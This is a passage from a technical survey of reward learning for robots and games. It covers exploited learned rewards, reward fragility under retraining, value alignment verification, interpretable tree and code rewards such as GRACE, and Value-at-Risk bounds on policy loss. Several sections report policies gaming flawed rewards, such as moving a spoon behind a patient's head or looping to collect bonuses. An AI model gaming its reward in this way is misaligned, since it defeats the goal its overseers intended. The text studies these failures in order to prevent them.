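Each learned reward gave the bad policy a higher total than the good one, so the reinforcement learning was not at fault. In the reaching task, the totals were 45.0 for the bad policy and 3.4 for the good one.

In the feeding task, for example, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most of the recordings. Suppose the spoon's position is +10 when it is 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −10 when it is 10 cm behind. In front of the mouth, position equals distance from the mouth, so a reward for lowering either one ranks the recordings equally well. The network learned to reward a lower position value, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head earned a higher reward than feeding the patient.

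In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. High speed was weakly linked to high reward in the recordings. Spinning was so much faster than any recorded motion that this link produced a huge reward. Gradient maps revealed the link, but the researchers already knew that the arm was spinning. Someone who saw the map first might have dismissed such a small effect. A hand-made input would have made the feeding error easier to find, if someone had thought to put the spoon behind the head.

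Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy but did not help with feeding, because the misleading measurement there, the spoon's position, is also necessary for the reward. Removing too much can be just as harmful. When the reward network received no information about the food on the spoon, the success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited information succeeded 99% of the time. Brown took a similar risk by hiding Seaquest's oxygen meter along with the score to prevent shortcuts.

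More accuracy didn't reliably help either. Some rewards that ranked 99.5% of comparisons correctly led to worse policies than rewards trained on less data that ranked 98.5% correctly. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for moving away from the situations in the training data, but this made performance even worse.

Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin. Inspecting the reward would not reveal this, so the company still has to test the policy.

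### Rewards that fail with a new learner

The company may want to reuse its reward to train a newer robot. Methods such as AIRL learn the reward and a policy together, so that policy's success doesn't show that the reward can train another one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing a finished reward and training a second policy on it from scratch. They had learned the rewards from simulated comparisons between recordings of the first policy, which was training at the same time.

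On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, more training improved the first policy but made the second policy worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a skilled first policy produces too many good recordings, so the reward contains little information about the clumsy behaviour that every new learner starts with.

A smaller experiment showed the problem more clearly. An agent earned a reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The first policy rarely left that room, so the data barely constrained the learned reward in the outer one. When the learned reward came from a single network, many of the second policies earned almost no true reward, far less than the first. When the researchers averaged five networks, all of the second policies did at least as well as the first.

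Averaging several networks helps because a learner seeks the highest reward it can find, even if that reward is an error. Suppose the best familiar cell has a reward of 2, and a network's values for 100 unfamiliar cells are random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of these errors is about 2.5 on average, so the robot would head for a cell with no real value. Averaging five networks with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the largest error to about 1.1, so the robot would choose the familiar cell instead. The real benefit is smaller because networks trained on similar data make similar mistakes.

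McKinney and colleagues used simple rewards and warn that their remedies may not work on larger tasks. In the small grid tasks, training the first policy for longer made no clear difference. But McKinney and colleagues make a good case for retraining as a routine check. They argue that if a reward works only alongside the policy it developed with, the method has in effect learned a policy. T-REX results already include this check, because T-REX finishes learning the reward before it trains any policy.

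### Explaining a reward to the people who use it

Someone who can't program may have to approve or correct the company's reward. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people teach a robot more efficiently when they can see what is missing from its reward.

Researchers can measure how well people understand a reward by asking them to use it. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023), participants saw a grid divided into regions with rewards from −1 to +1. They had to rank the features in one question and mark the path that would earn the most in another.

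Sanneman and Shah compared many ways of explaining a reward in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Rewards with more features took more mental effort and left people with a poorer understanding. Giving people the reward directly worked well however complicated it was, but complete or nearly complete information took more effort. Abstractions, which summarise the reward, were the next most effective, and for complicated rewards they took less effort and people liked them better.

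For the warehouse robot, the direct approach would be to tell the safety officer that the penalty for a wet cell is four times that for a dry one. But Wehner and colleagues point out that the explanations Sanneman and Shah studied require linear rewards. A neural reward has no list of feature weights to show the officer, which is one argument for building rewards in a readable form from the start.

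### A driving test for robots

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a test that uses as few questions as possible and lets an examiner check whether a robot is aligned without knowing how it works inside. They call a robot aligned if its policy is optimal under the examiner's reward. The robot's own reward can differ from the examiner's, as long as every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward is also optimal under the examiner's.

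When both rewards are linear, the examiner can turn this into a list of inequalities. Let **w′** be the robot's weights, and let μ(s,a) be the expected feature counts from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards by the examiner's reward. For every state, every best action a and every worse action b, the test requires

**w′**·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) > 0.

A robot that satisfies all the inequalities is aligned, but many of them follow from others, so the test can leave those out. Suppose the company thinks the penalty for a wet cell, w, should be 20 times the penalty for a dry one, d. At the first warehouse, the robot must take the dry route, so w must be more than 3d. At the second, it must take the detour, so w must be more than 10d. If d is positive, the second requirement guarantees the first. The examiner therefore only needs to ask whether the robot prefers 10 dry cells to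 12, which checks that d is positive, and whether it prefers the detour at the second warehouse.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The examiner must know their own reward, the robot must always act optimally under its own, and both rewards must be weighted sums of the same features. The robot's answers must also reflect the reward it acts on. If the examiner can only see which action the robot takes in a given state, no test can prove exact alignment, because the robot might choose differently next time.

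Brown and colleagues also tried the approach with examiners who can compare trips but can't write down their reward. In a driving simulator, a program standing in for the examiner answered up to 100 comparisons, and the computer turned the answers into a short test. The best tests separated all the aligned rewards from the misaligned ones, and one had only six questions. In a small pilot study with preferences from real people, the test was 72% accurate.

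Checking a reward can take much less information than learning one. The company needed more and more floor layouts to narrow down the penalty for a wet cell. Brown and colleagues prove that two test environments are enough if the examiner can build any environment and see the robot's entire optimal policy in it, though few examiners can do this. A robot that passes both tests is aligned, to within a chosen error, in every environment with the same states and reward.

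Such a test can reject a robot but can't correct it. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, propose a method that does both. They describe a self-driving car whose training data shows a driver stopping for people walking dogs, but contains no dogs on their own. The demonstrator picks a situation, and the program shows the reward there and how much each feature contributed to it. If the dog contributed too little, the demonstrator rejects the explanation and chooses a better one from other rewards that also fit the recordings. The program then updates its reward and repeats this until the demonstrator accepts every explanation. Mahmud and colleagues report good results in five simulated domains, but the method depends on the demonstrator picking the situations that matter.

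Choosing the right comparisons is also the hard part of testing a neural reward. Tien and colleagues' reward for a reaching arm ranked 96.6% of ordinary comparisons correctly, so it would have about an 81% chance of passing a test of six such comparisons. It correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it scored a folded arm that was also spinning above both, and a tester is unlikely to think of checking that case. The surest way to find such a case is to train a policy on the reward in a simulator, watch what it does and check whether the reward scores that behavior above a good recording.

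## Learning rewards as decision trees or code

An engineer can require the reward to take a form that people can read, instead of searching a neural network for flaws. The warehouse reward is already readable because it consists of two numbers, but two numbers can't capture most real preferences.

### What each form can express

A linear reward is the easiest to check, because the sign and size of each weight show whether a feature raises or lowers the reward and by how much. But it can't express preferences that depend on a combination of features. Suppose the company minds water only when the robot is carrying paper. The weight on "this cell is wet" must be zero because an empty robot may cross puddles, and the weight on "the robot is carrying paper" must be zero because paper is safe on a dry floor. Carrying paper through a puddle then has no penalty either. Adding a third feature, "wet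 cell while carrying paper", would fix this, but the engineer has to think of it in advance.

A decision tree can find such combinations in the data. Each branching point is a yes-or-no question about the state, and each end point, or leaf, holds a reward. A reader can follow the questions down to a leaf and see which conditions produced its reward. Trees represent gradual effects poorly because each leaf holds only one number. If the penalty should rise steadily from 0 to 1 with the robot's speed, and by the same amount with the height of its load, keeping the error from each feature within 0.05 takes 10 steps per feature. The two features together then need 100 leaves, while a linear reward needs two weights.

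A program can combine arithmetic with conditional tests and store what happened earlier. For example, one line of code can penalise only the first puddle of each trip, but a reward that depends only on the current state can't do this unless the state records earlier puddles. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) proposes a more restricted form for such rewards, a kind of flow chart in which readable formulas determine when to move from one stage of the task to the next. Programs are more flexible, but a reader may have to trace many interacting lines to work out a single reward.

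### Growing a tree from comparisons

Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned trees from people's comparisons of pairs of recordings. A tree's questions change in jumps, so the computer can't adjust them gradually as it would a network's weights. The method instead builds the tree in stages:

1. The computer gives each recording a score that explains the comparisons as well as possible.
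2. It spreads each score evenly over the steps of the recording. A leaf's reward is the average for all the steps that fall into it.
3. It grows the tree by repeatedly adding the question that best separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones.
4. It removes questions one at a time and keeps the version with the best balance between explaining the comparisons and having few leaves.

The even spreading in the second stage can distort the reward. Suppose one recording crosses 10 dry cells and scores −10, while another crosses 8 dry and 2 wet cells and scores −16. True penalties of 1 per dry cell and 4 per wet cell would produce these scores. Spreading the scores evenly gives −1 per step in the first recording and −1.6 in the second. The leaf for wet cells therefore gets −1.6, and the leaf for dry cells gets (10 × −1 + 8 × −1.6)/18, or about −1.27. The tree ranks the two recordings correctly,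 but a reader would conclude that a wet cell is only 1.3 times as bad as a dry one. A robot trained on it would take the short route through the water. Bewley and Lecue kept the even spread because the alternatives they tried were more sensitive to small changes in the data.

Each task used about 600 comparisons, which take a person roughly an hour to make. When the comparisons were generated from the true reward, the resulting policies performed as well or nearly as well as policies trained on that reward in all four simulated tasks. With comparisons from 62 people, the method worked on two tasks, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, and failed on the other two.

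In one of the failures, a simulated car sometimes ignored its goal. The top of the tree sensibly gave the highest reward for being within 1.16 units of the goal. Further down, the tree penalised leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead to a goal on that side, and the lower branches were fitted to this coincidence. Bewley and Lecue could identify the faulty branches, but they looked for them after seeing the car fail.

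### What the trees cost in performance

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, compared trees with neural networks on three simulated flying tasks, using 1,000 comparisons generated from a known reward. They also tried a new splitting rule, which chooses the split that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong. The table shows the median loss over ten repeats. A loss of 0 means the policy did as well as one using the true reward, and 1 means it did no better than random actions.

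| Task | Neural network | Tree, new splitting rule | Tree, original splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying in formation | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chasing another jet | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Landing | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

With the better rule, trees fell short of the true reward by 4 to 12% of the gap between the true reward and random flying. The shortfall was largest in formation flying, where the true reward was linear and the simplest of the three. This is consistent with trees being poor at representing gradual effects, although Bewley and colleagues say that three tasks are too few to establish the pattern.

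In return, they could check the reward against what the task required. The best tree for chasing had 17 leaves. It correctly gave a low reward below an altitude of 50, and the policy broke that limit in only 8 of 500 flights. But the ideal distance from the other jet was 20, and the tree's smallest distance threshold was 43.3. The tree also used measurements that were not part of the true reward.

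The rewards in a tree built this way can also be traced to the data behind them. One leaf gave a suspiciously high reward to a distant position, and the researchers traced it to a single step of one good flight. To explain the low reward below the altitude limit, they found 49 comparisons between a flight that had dropped below it and one that had reached the neighbouring leaf. The second flight was preferred in all 49. An engineer who disagreed with the rule could review those judgments.

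### Trees that train like neural networks

These trees need measurements such as altitude and distance, which a camera image doesn't provide. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replaced each yes-or-no question with a probability. At each branching point, an input **x**, such as the pixels of an image, goes left with probability

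1 / (1 + exp(−(**v**·**x** + c))),

where **v** and c are learned numbers. The reward is the average over all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. A small change in **v** now makes a small change in the reward, so the computer can train the whole tree at once with T-REX's loss on ranked pairs.

Averaging makes the reward harder to read because every leaf contributes to every reward value. Kalra and Brown therefore also tried a "hard" version that uses only the most probable leaf. If the left leaf is worth 1 and the right leaf 0, a state with a 60% probability of going left has a soft reward of 0.6 and a hard reward of 1. At 49%, the soft reward is 0.49 and the hard reward is 0. The hard version is easier to trace, but its reward doesn't change as a learner approaches the boundary.

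Kalra and Brown first tested the method on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The true reward also required the cart to stay on a section of track, but in the training data the pole nearly always fell before the cart could leave. The learned tree had three questions, and plotting them showed that the reward depended on the pole's angle and hardly at all on the cart's position. Policies trained on the hard version of the tree scored a perfect 200 from the usual start but 7.7 when the cart started at the edge of the track, where policies trained on the true reward scored 172. A neural reward had the same fault, but it became visible only after a policy was trained. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because normal tests don't reveal it. They expected the flaw when they built the data, so the experiment doesn't show that someone who didn't suspect it would have found it.

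The Atari results are better evidence on that point. For each question in the tree, the researchers ranked the screens by their probability of going left and looked at the highest and lowest. In Breakout, the tree rewarded screens with many missing bricks rather than the act of hitting a brick. In Beam Rider, it gave no reward for screens with a yellow flash. The screen flashes yellow both when the player destroys an enemy and when the player loses a life, and the tree apparently treated both as bad. Policies trained on this reward hid at the edge of the screen and never fired. T-REX policies did the same, but nobody could have predicted that from the T-REX network.

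Readability cost little in simple tasks and a lot in Atari. On a grid where each cell showed a handwritten digit from 0 to 9, policies trained on the hard tree earned 92.9% of the best possible return, compared with 97.3% for the soft tree and 97.7% for a neural network. In the Atari games, the best hard trees scored 17 in Breakout and 64 in Beam Rider, against 49 and 255 for T-REX. (These are averages of the middle half of the results, which limits the effect of lucky runs.)

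The digit tree had 15 branching points, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to tell how it worked. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains that people usually consider soft trees less interpretable than ordinary ones because each question mixes many features and an input travels down every branch at once. When the inputs are images, an engineer can't read the questions and has to guess their meaning from heat maps and example screens, much as with a neural network.

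### Programs with blanks to fill in

Before language models could write usable code, *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) relied on an engineer to write the reward program. The engineer leaves the program's numbers blank and adds constraints such as "reaching the goal must earn the most". An algorithm then searches for numbers that make the behaviour the program rewards most hard to distinguish from the expert's.

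A reward function can have the right structure and still encourage the wrong behavior if its values are badly chosen. In one task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. If the reward is 1 for picking up the key and −0.5 for dropping it, the agent gains 0.5 each time it does both, so it can earn more by repeating this forever than by opening the door. A reader could check for this loophole by adding the two values.

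Ten demonstrations were enough to train good policies, and in two of the three tasks one worked as well. The adversarial imitation method GAIL got almost no reward in the key-and-door task from the same ten demonstrations. The finished programs also worked in larger mazes than those in the demonstrations.

### How GRACE writes a reward

In GRACE, Apple's method, a language model writes the whole program. Sapora and colleagues give it no description of the task. The method works as follows:

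1. The language model reads some expert demonstrations and writes a set of reward functions in Python.
2. The computer scores each function by how well it separates expert states from other states, which at first come from random behaviour.
3. It picks functions to revise, favouring those with high scores. The language model receives the code along with examples of states it got wrong and the rewards it gave them, and writes a corrected version. The best functions survive to the next round.
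4. An agent trains for a limited time on the best reward. The states it visits join the non-expert examples, and the process repeats.

The score comes from AIRL, the adversarial method described earlier. Each reward R(s) is converted into an estimated probability that the state came from the expert,

D(s) = exp(R(s)) / (exp(R(s)) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy would take the recorded action. The score is the average of ln D(s) over expert states plus the average of ln(1 − D(s)) over the others. Suppose π(a | s) is 0.25 throughout. A function that gives expert states 2 and other states −3 scores −0.21, while one that gives every state 0 scores −1.83. The best possible score is 0.

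The fourth step is meant to catch rewards that an agent can exploit, but Sapora and colleagues used it only in the experiments with simulated robots, where they repeated it ten times. In the other experiments, they gave the language model only the original recordings.

### What GRACE achieved

BabyAI is a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". The table gives success rates for some of the 20 levels. The researchers invented the last three, so the language model could not have seen them in its training data.

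| Level | Policy trained on true reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| GoToDoor | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Open | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| PlaceBetween | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| OpenMatchingDoor | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| SortColors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on every level, and at least as well as the true reward on 16 of the 20. It can beat the true reward because that reward comes only on success, while GRACE's programs often add a bonus for getting closer to the goal.

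The comparison with GAIL is uneven because GAIL's reward model had to interpret images, while GRACE's programs received a grid of numbers giving the type and colour of each object. For both methods, the researchers counted only the last state of each expert run as a good example, because BabyAI levels end on success, so the methods only had to learn to recognise a finished task. In the warehouse, a reward learned this way could identify the loading bay but would contain nothing about the water on the way there.

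On simulated robots, the inputs are long lists of positions and speeds. These are the average returns, with GRACE using either of two language models:

| Robot | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 10 demos | GAIL, 200 demos | AIRL, 200 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
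| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE only slightly outperforms GAIL with 200 demonstrations on the first three robots, and it does worse on Humanoid, which has the most measurements. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggles to reason about such long lists of numbers. Memery and Subr (2026) offer a possible remedy in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*. They use small programs to turn the raw numbers into named events, such as a ball rolling over an obstacle, and find that language models then write better reward programs. They tested this on physics puzzles with goals stated in words, not on demonstrations from robots.

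GRACE also moves some of the computation from the inner loop to the language model. Each robot task averaged about 2,000 calls to the model, in addition to training the agents.

### Reading the code

Sapora and colleagues call their rewards "inherently interpretable and verifiable", but they did not test whether people could interpret or verify them. The two complete programs they publish give some idea of how well people could do so.

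One reward program, for setting a timer on an Android phone, is about 220 lines long. According to a comment in the code, typing the right digits counts as success even if the timer hasn't started, so a reader can easily find this rule and decide whether it is acceptable. A less obvious rule is that the program defaults to one minute if it finds no number in the instruction. An agent asked for a timer of "half an hour" would therefore earn full reward for setting it to 60 seconds. Few test instructions would expose this, but a careful reader can find it without running the program.

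The other program, for Hopper, is only about 35 lines long but easier to misread. It refers to the robot's measurements by number, so a reader needs a separate list to know what "feature 0" is. The program penalizes negative values of feature 0, although its comments say they are typical of the expert and earn a bonus. The code adds twice the feature's value when that value is negative, and a later line subtracts half its absolute value. A value of −1 therefore lowers the reward by 2.5, while a value of +1 lowers it by 2. Performance doesn't reveal this mismatch either, since GRACE's policies for Hopper did almost as well as those trained on the true reward.

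Clear code can also express the wrong goal. In a level where the agent had to open two doors in order, GRACE often produced rewards that ignored the order. In SortColors, some of its rewards checked that the agent had picked up and dropped both balls, but not where it had dropped them. Sapora and colleagues say that one relevant counterexample fixes such errors, but someone still has to notice that a rule is missing, which is harder than spotting a bad rule.

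Rewards written as decision trees or code still mostly cannot use raw images, because nobody can write down a rule for recognising a cat from its pixels. Sapora and colleagues suggest letting the program call a trained object detector. The engineer could then read the rules, but would have to trust a neural network to determine when they apply.

### How much the language model already knew

GAIL's success rate with eight demonstrations was close to zero on most BabyAI levels, so GRACE must get much of its information from a source other than the demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues credit the "strong priors" of language models, meaning the information already in the models before they are given any demonstrations.

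In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write reward code from a description of the task, without any demonstrations. On a version of the key-and-door task, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time with only the original reward for reaching the goal, and 58.3% with the model's first attempt at adding intermediate rewards. After up to three revisions based on short training runs, they succeeded 97.6% of the time. The first attempts varied widely. One gave 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles collecting it and succeeded about 5% of the time.

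This setup had the advantage over IRL of a written task description and a measured success rate to guide the revisions. The prompts also listed common mistakes in reward design. When Wang and colleagues removed this list and the diagnoses based on it, success after revision fell to 68.6%, so the people who wrote the list deserve some of the credit.

Zhou and Li's results also suggest that much of the saving in demonstrations came from prior knowledge. Their engineer supplied the structure by hand, and one demonstration was enough for two tasks. But the demonstrations still contributed something. When the researchers filled the blanks with random numbers that satisfied the constraints, agents in one maze learned more slowly than with no extra rewards.

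The evidence from GRACE is mixed on whether the language model learns from the data or relies on what it already knows. An early BabyAI program had a wrong code for a colour and no rule for boxes, and the model corrected both after seeing the program's errors, so it was learning from the data. But BabyAI has been public since 2018, and the model may have known its rules. Of the three invented levels, the true reward produced a good policy only in OpenMatchingDoor, where GRACE succeeded less than half as often. Running GRACE with no demonstrations, or with the meanings of the objects swapped so that general knowledge misleads it, would be a more direct test, but Sapora and colleagues report neither experiment.

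A language model would probably penalise wet cells before seeing any recordings, because people generally keep robots out of water. But the route at the second site depends on the size of the warehouse company's penalty, which general knowledge doesn't include.

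## Bounding how badly a policy could do

The company may never learn exactly how large the wet-cell penalty is, but it can still calculate how much a wrong guess could worsen the robot's policy. Brown wants a safe IRL algorithm to provide an upper limit, with a stated level of confidence, on how much worse that policy could be than the best one. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) proposed the first practical way to calculate this limit.

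They measure policy loss, which is how much less return a policy earns than the best policy would under the same reward:

loss(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R).

Here V^π(R) is the average return of the policy π under the reward R, and V*(R) is the highest average return any policy could earn. The policy doesn't have to come from the demonstrations. *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) describes a hospital robot that comes from the factory with a policy for lifting an average patient. Before the robot lifts someone with a back injury, an experienced carer could demonstrate the lift, and the hospital could then calculate how far the factory policy might fall short of the best policy by the carer's standards.

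### The worst case over all rewards

Since nobody knows the true reward, a cautious option is to find the reward that makes the policy look worst. If the reward is linear and the absolute values of its weights add up to 1, the worst reward puts all the weight on the feature whose expected counts differ most between the policy and an optimal demonstrator. The largest possible loss is that difference, which follows from the inequality behind feature matching.

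Brown and Niekum call this the worst-case feature-count bound. It takes almost no computation, but it can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the robot takes the short route at the first warehouse, across 4 dry and 2 wet cells, while the worker crosses 10 dry ones. The dry counts differ by 6 and the wet counts by 2, so the bound is the larger difference, 6. The reward that produces this loss gives +1 for every dry cell and 0 for every wet one. A worker with those preferences would have kept driving over dry cells instead of heading for the loading bay. Among the rewards that fit the recording, the short route loses at most 2.

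The bound also holds only if the demonstrator is optimal and the recordings are complete and numerous enough to give accurate counts. Like feature matching, it can't help at the second site, where the company has no recordings.

### Value at Risk on the wet floor

Brown and Niekum instead consider how probable each reward is. They use Value at Risk (VaR), a measure from finance. The 95% VaR is the loss that the policy has a 95% probability of not exceeding, given the posterior over rewards.

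We can calculate it by hand for the warehouse. As before, the penalties for a dry and a wet cell satisfy d + w = 1, and given a recording of a worker who never errs, w is equally likely to be any value between 0.75 and 1. At the second site, the total penalty is 5d + w for crossing the wet cell and 15d for going around.

If the detour is the better route, crossing loses w − 10d, which equals 11w − 10. This loss grows with w, so the 95% VaR is the loss 95% of the way up the range, at w = 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.9875, where it is about 0.86. If crossing is the better route, the detour loses 10 − 11w. This loss shrinks as w grows, so the 95% VaR is the loss 5% of the way up the range, at w = 0.7625, where it is about 1.61.

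| | Crossing the wet cell | Going around |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is the worse route | 36.4% | 63.6% |
| Average loss | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 95% VaR of the loss | 0.86 | 1.61 |
| Largest loss that fits the recording | 1.00 | 1.75 |

Crossing looks safer by every measure, but there is more than a one in three chance that it is the wrong choice. Recording more trips at the first site would not change any of these numbers.

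A loss of 0.86 is hard to judge on its own. At w = 0.9875, the total penalty is 1.05 for crossing and 0.19 for the detour, so the robot would incur more than five times the necessary penalty. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) divide the loss by the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random, so that 0 means as good as the best policy and 1 means no better than random. A company could then ask for a loss of at most 10% without knowing the reward's units.

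### Reading the bound from samples

With eight kinds of floor, or a worker who sometimes makes mistakes, nobody can work out the posterior by hand. Brown and Niekum's method samples it instead:

1. The computer runs the random walk of Bayesian IRL and collects a list of reward functions, in which more probable rewards appear more often.
2. For each reward on the list, it calculates the return of the best policy and subtracts the return of the policy under test.
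3. It sorts the resulting losses from smallest to largest.
4. It reports a loss near the top of the sorted list as the bound.

Estimating the 95% VaR as the 95th smallest of 100 sampled losses can give too low a value, because the sample may by chance contain too few of the rewards under which the policy does badly.

If the samples are independent, each has a 95% chance of falling below the true VaR. The jth smallest loss is above the true VaR whenever at most j − 1 samples fall below it. For n samples and a VaR level α, the probability of this is

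Σ C(n,i) αⁱ (1−α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to j − 1,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n. This is the formula that Trinh and colleagues give. For 100 samples and the 95% VaR, the results are as follows:

| Loss reported as the bound | Probability that it is above the true 95% VaR |
|---|---|
| 95th smallest | 38% |
| 98th smallest | 88% |
| 99th smallest | 96% |
| Largest | 99% |

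An engineer who wants 95% confidence therefore has to report the 99th smallest loss. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest loss doesn't give 95% confidence, because the chance that all n samples fall below the true VaR is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. The 99% VaR needs at least 299 samples.

The 95% in "95% VaR" allows for uncertainty about what the worker wants, which only more informative demonstrations can reduce. The 95% confidence level covers the sampling error in estimating the VaR, which shrinks with more computing. For crossing the wet cell, the exact VaR is 0.86. The bound from 100 samples, which is the 99th smallest loss, would be about 0.95 on average. With 10,000 independent samples, it would be about 0.87.

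The samples from a random walk aren't independent, because each reward is a small change to the one before. If neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.9, for example, about 1,900 of them estimate an average as well as 100 independent ones. Brown and Niekum ran the walk for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th after that, leaving about 495 samples. With a correlation of 0.9 between steps, neighbouring kept samples would have a correlation of only 0.12.

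Brown and Niekum used a normal approximation instead of the exact formula. For 495 samples, the approximation selects the 478th smallest loss, while the exact formula requires the 479th. The actual confidence is therefore about 94% instead of 95%, which makes little practical difference. The general theorem they cite guarantees only that the approximation's error is at most 16 percentage points at this sample size.

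### Tests on random grids

Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random worlds of 9 by 9 cells. Each cell had one of eight features, such as a type of terrain, and each world had a randomly chosen reward. Moves went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. The demonstrations were 100 steps long and came from an optimal policy. Brown and Niekum evaluated policies from Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm, to compare their own bound with the guarantee that Syed and Schapire had proved for that algorithm.

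In the table, the figures for the VaR bounds show how far the bound exceeded the true loss on average. The figures for Syed and Schapire's guarantee appear to be the guarantee itself, because they shrink in exact inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations.

| | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Worlds where the bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
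| 99% VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire, as published | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire, recalculated | 101.9 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 100% |

The recalculated row uses Brown and Niekum's stated discount factor of 0.9 and confidence level of 95%. Their published row contains the error described earlier, which also produced the figure of 23,146 demonstrations.

Both versions of the older guarantee are useless with so few demonstrations. In these worlds, the rewards of any two cells differ by at most 1, so no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and every policy satisfies a guarantee that the loss is below 102. Even with the correct constant, the guarantee is uninformative until there are more than 100 demonstrations. The VaR bound from a single demonstration exceeded the true loss by less than a tenth of the maximum possible loss.

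The VaR bound also worked well for policies unrelated to the demonstrations. The researchers took the optimal policy and replaced its action with a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After nine demonstrations, the bounds held in more than 95% of worlds. After one demonstration, the 95% VaR bound failed more often as the policy got worse, and only the 99% version stayed accurate. The worst-case feature-count bound overshot by about four times as much as the loosest VaR bound.

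The test favoured the Bayesian method because the researchers drew the true rewards from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior, and the demonstrators were as reliable as the method assumed. A bound that holds 98% of the time under these conditions may hold less often for a real worker.

Brown and Niekum give a small example of why the VaR bound needs fewer demonstrations. In a grid with several starting cells, two demonstrations brought the VaR bound below 0.0074. The worst-case bound stayed high until a third demonstration covered the last starting cell. The third was redundant because the first two had already shown which cells to avoid, and the computer could work out the best route from the remaining start using its map of the grid. The worst-case bound compares feature counts without using the map.

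### A driving test

Brown and Niekum knew the true reward in the random grids, so they could check the bound against it. For a more realistic test, they built a driving simulator in which a car moves faster than the surrounding traffic on a three-lane motorway. The reward could depend on whether the car was in a particular lane or on either verge, and on whether it was hitting another car. The method received one 100-step demonstration, in which the car changed lanes at random but never crashed or left the road.

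The researchers then used the bounds to rank three policies. "Right-safe" avoids collisions and prefers the right lane. "On-road" stays on the road but ignores other cars. "Nasty" stays on the road and tries to hit them. The table gives averages over 20 repeats. A smaller bound on the loss is better.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 95% VaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-safe | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
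| On-road | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Nasty | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The VaR bound ranked the policies correctly, while the worst-case bound ranked right-safe, the only safe policy, last. The car is always in some lane but only occasionally in a collision, so lane counts differ much more between policies than collision counts do. The demonstrator used all three lanes, and right-safe mostly used one, so the worst case for right-safe was a reward that depends only on lanes. Such a reward is improbable under the Boltzmann model, because a demonstrator with strong lane preferences wouldn't have changed lanes at random.

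However, the bounds for the safe policy and the one that ignored traffic were close, at 0.85 and 1.09. One demonstration was enough to rank the two policies but left a lot of doubt about how much worse a collision is than being in the wrong lane. A user who accepted losses of up to 1.1 would have approved the policy that ignored traffic, which crashed 14 times.

The simulator did not provide transition probabilities, so the method had to learn the value of each action by trial and error for every sampled reward. This is feasible with a handful of yes-or-no features but not with a camera image.

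### Sampling rewards for video games

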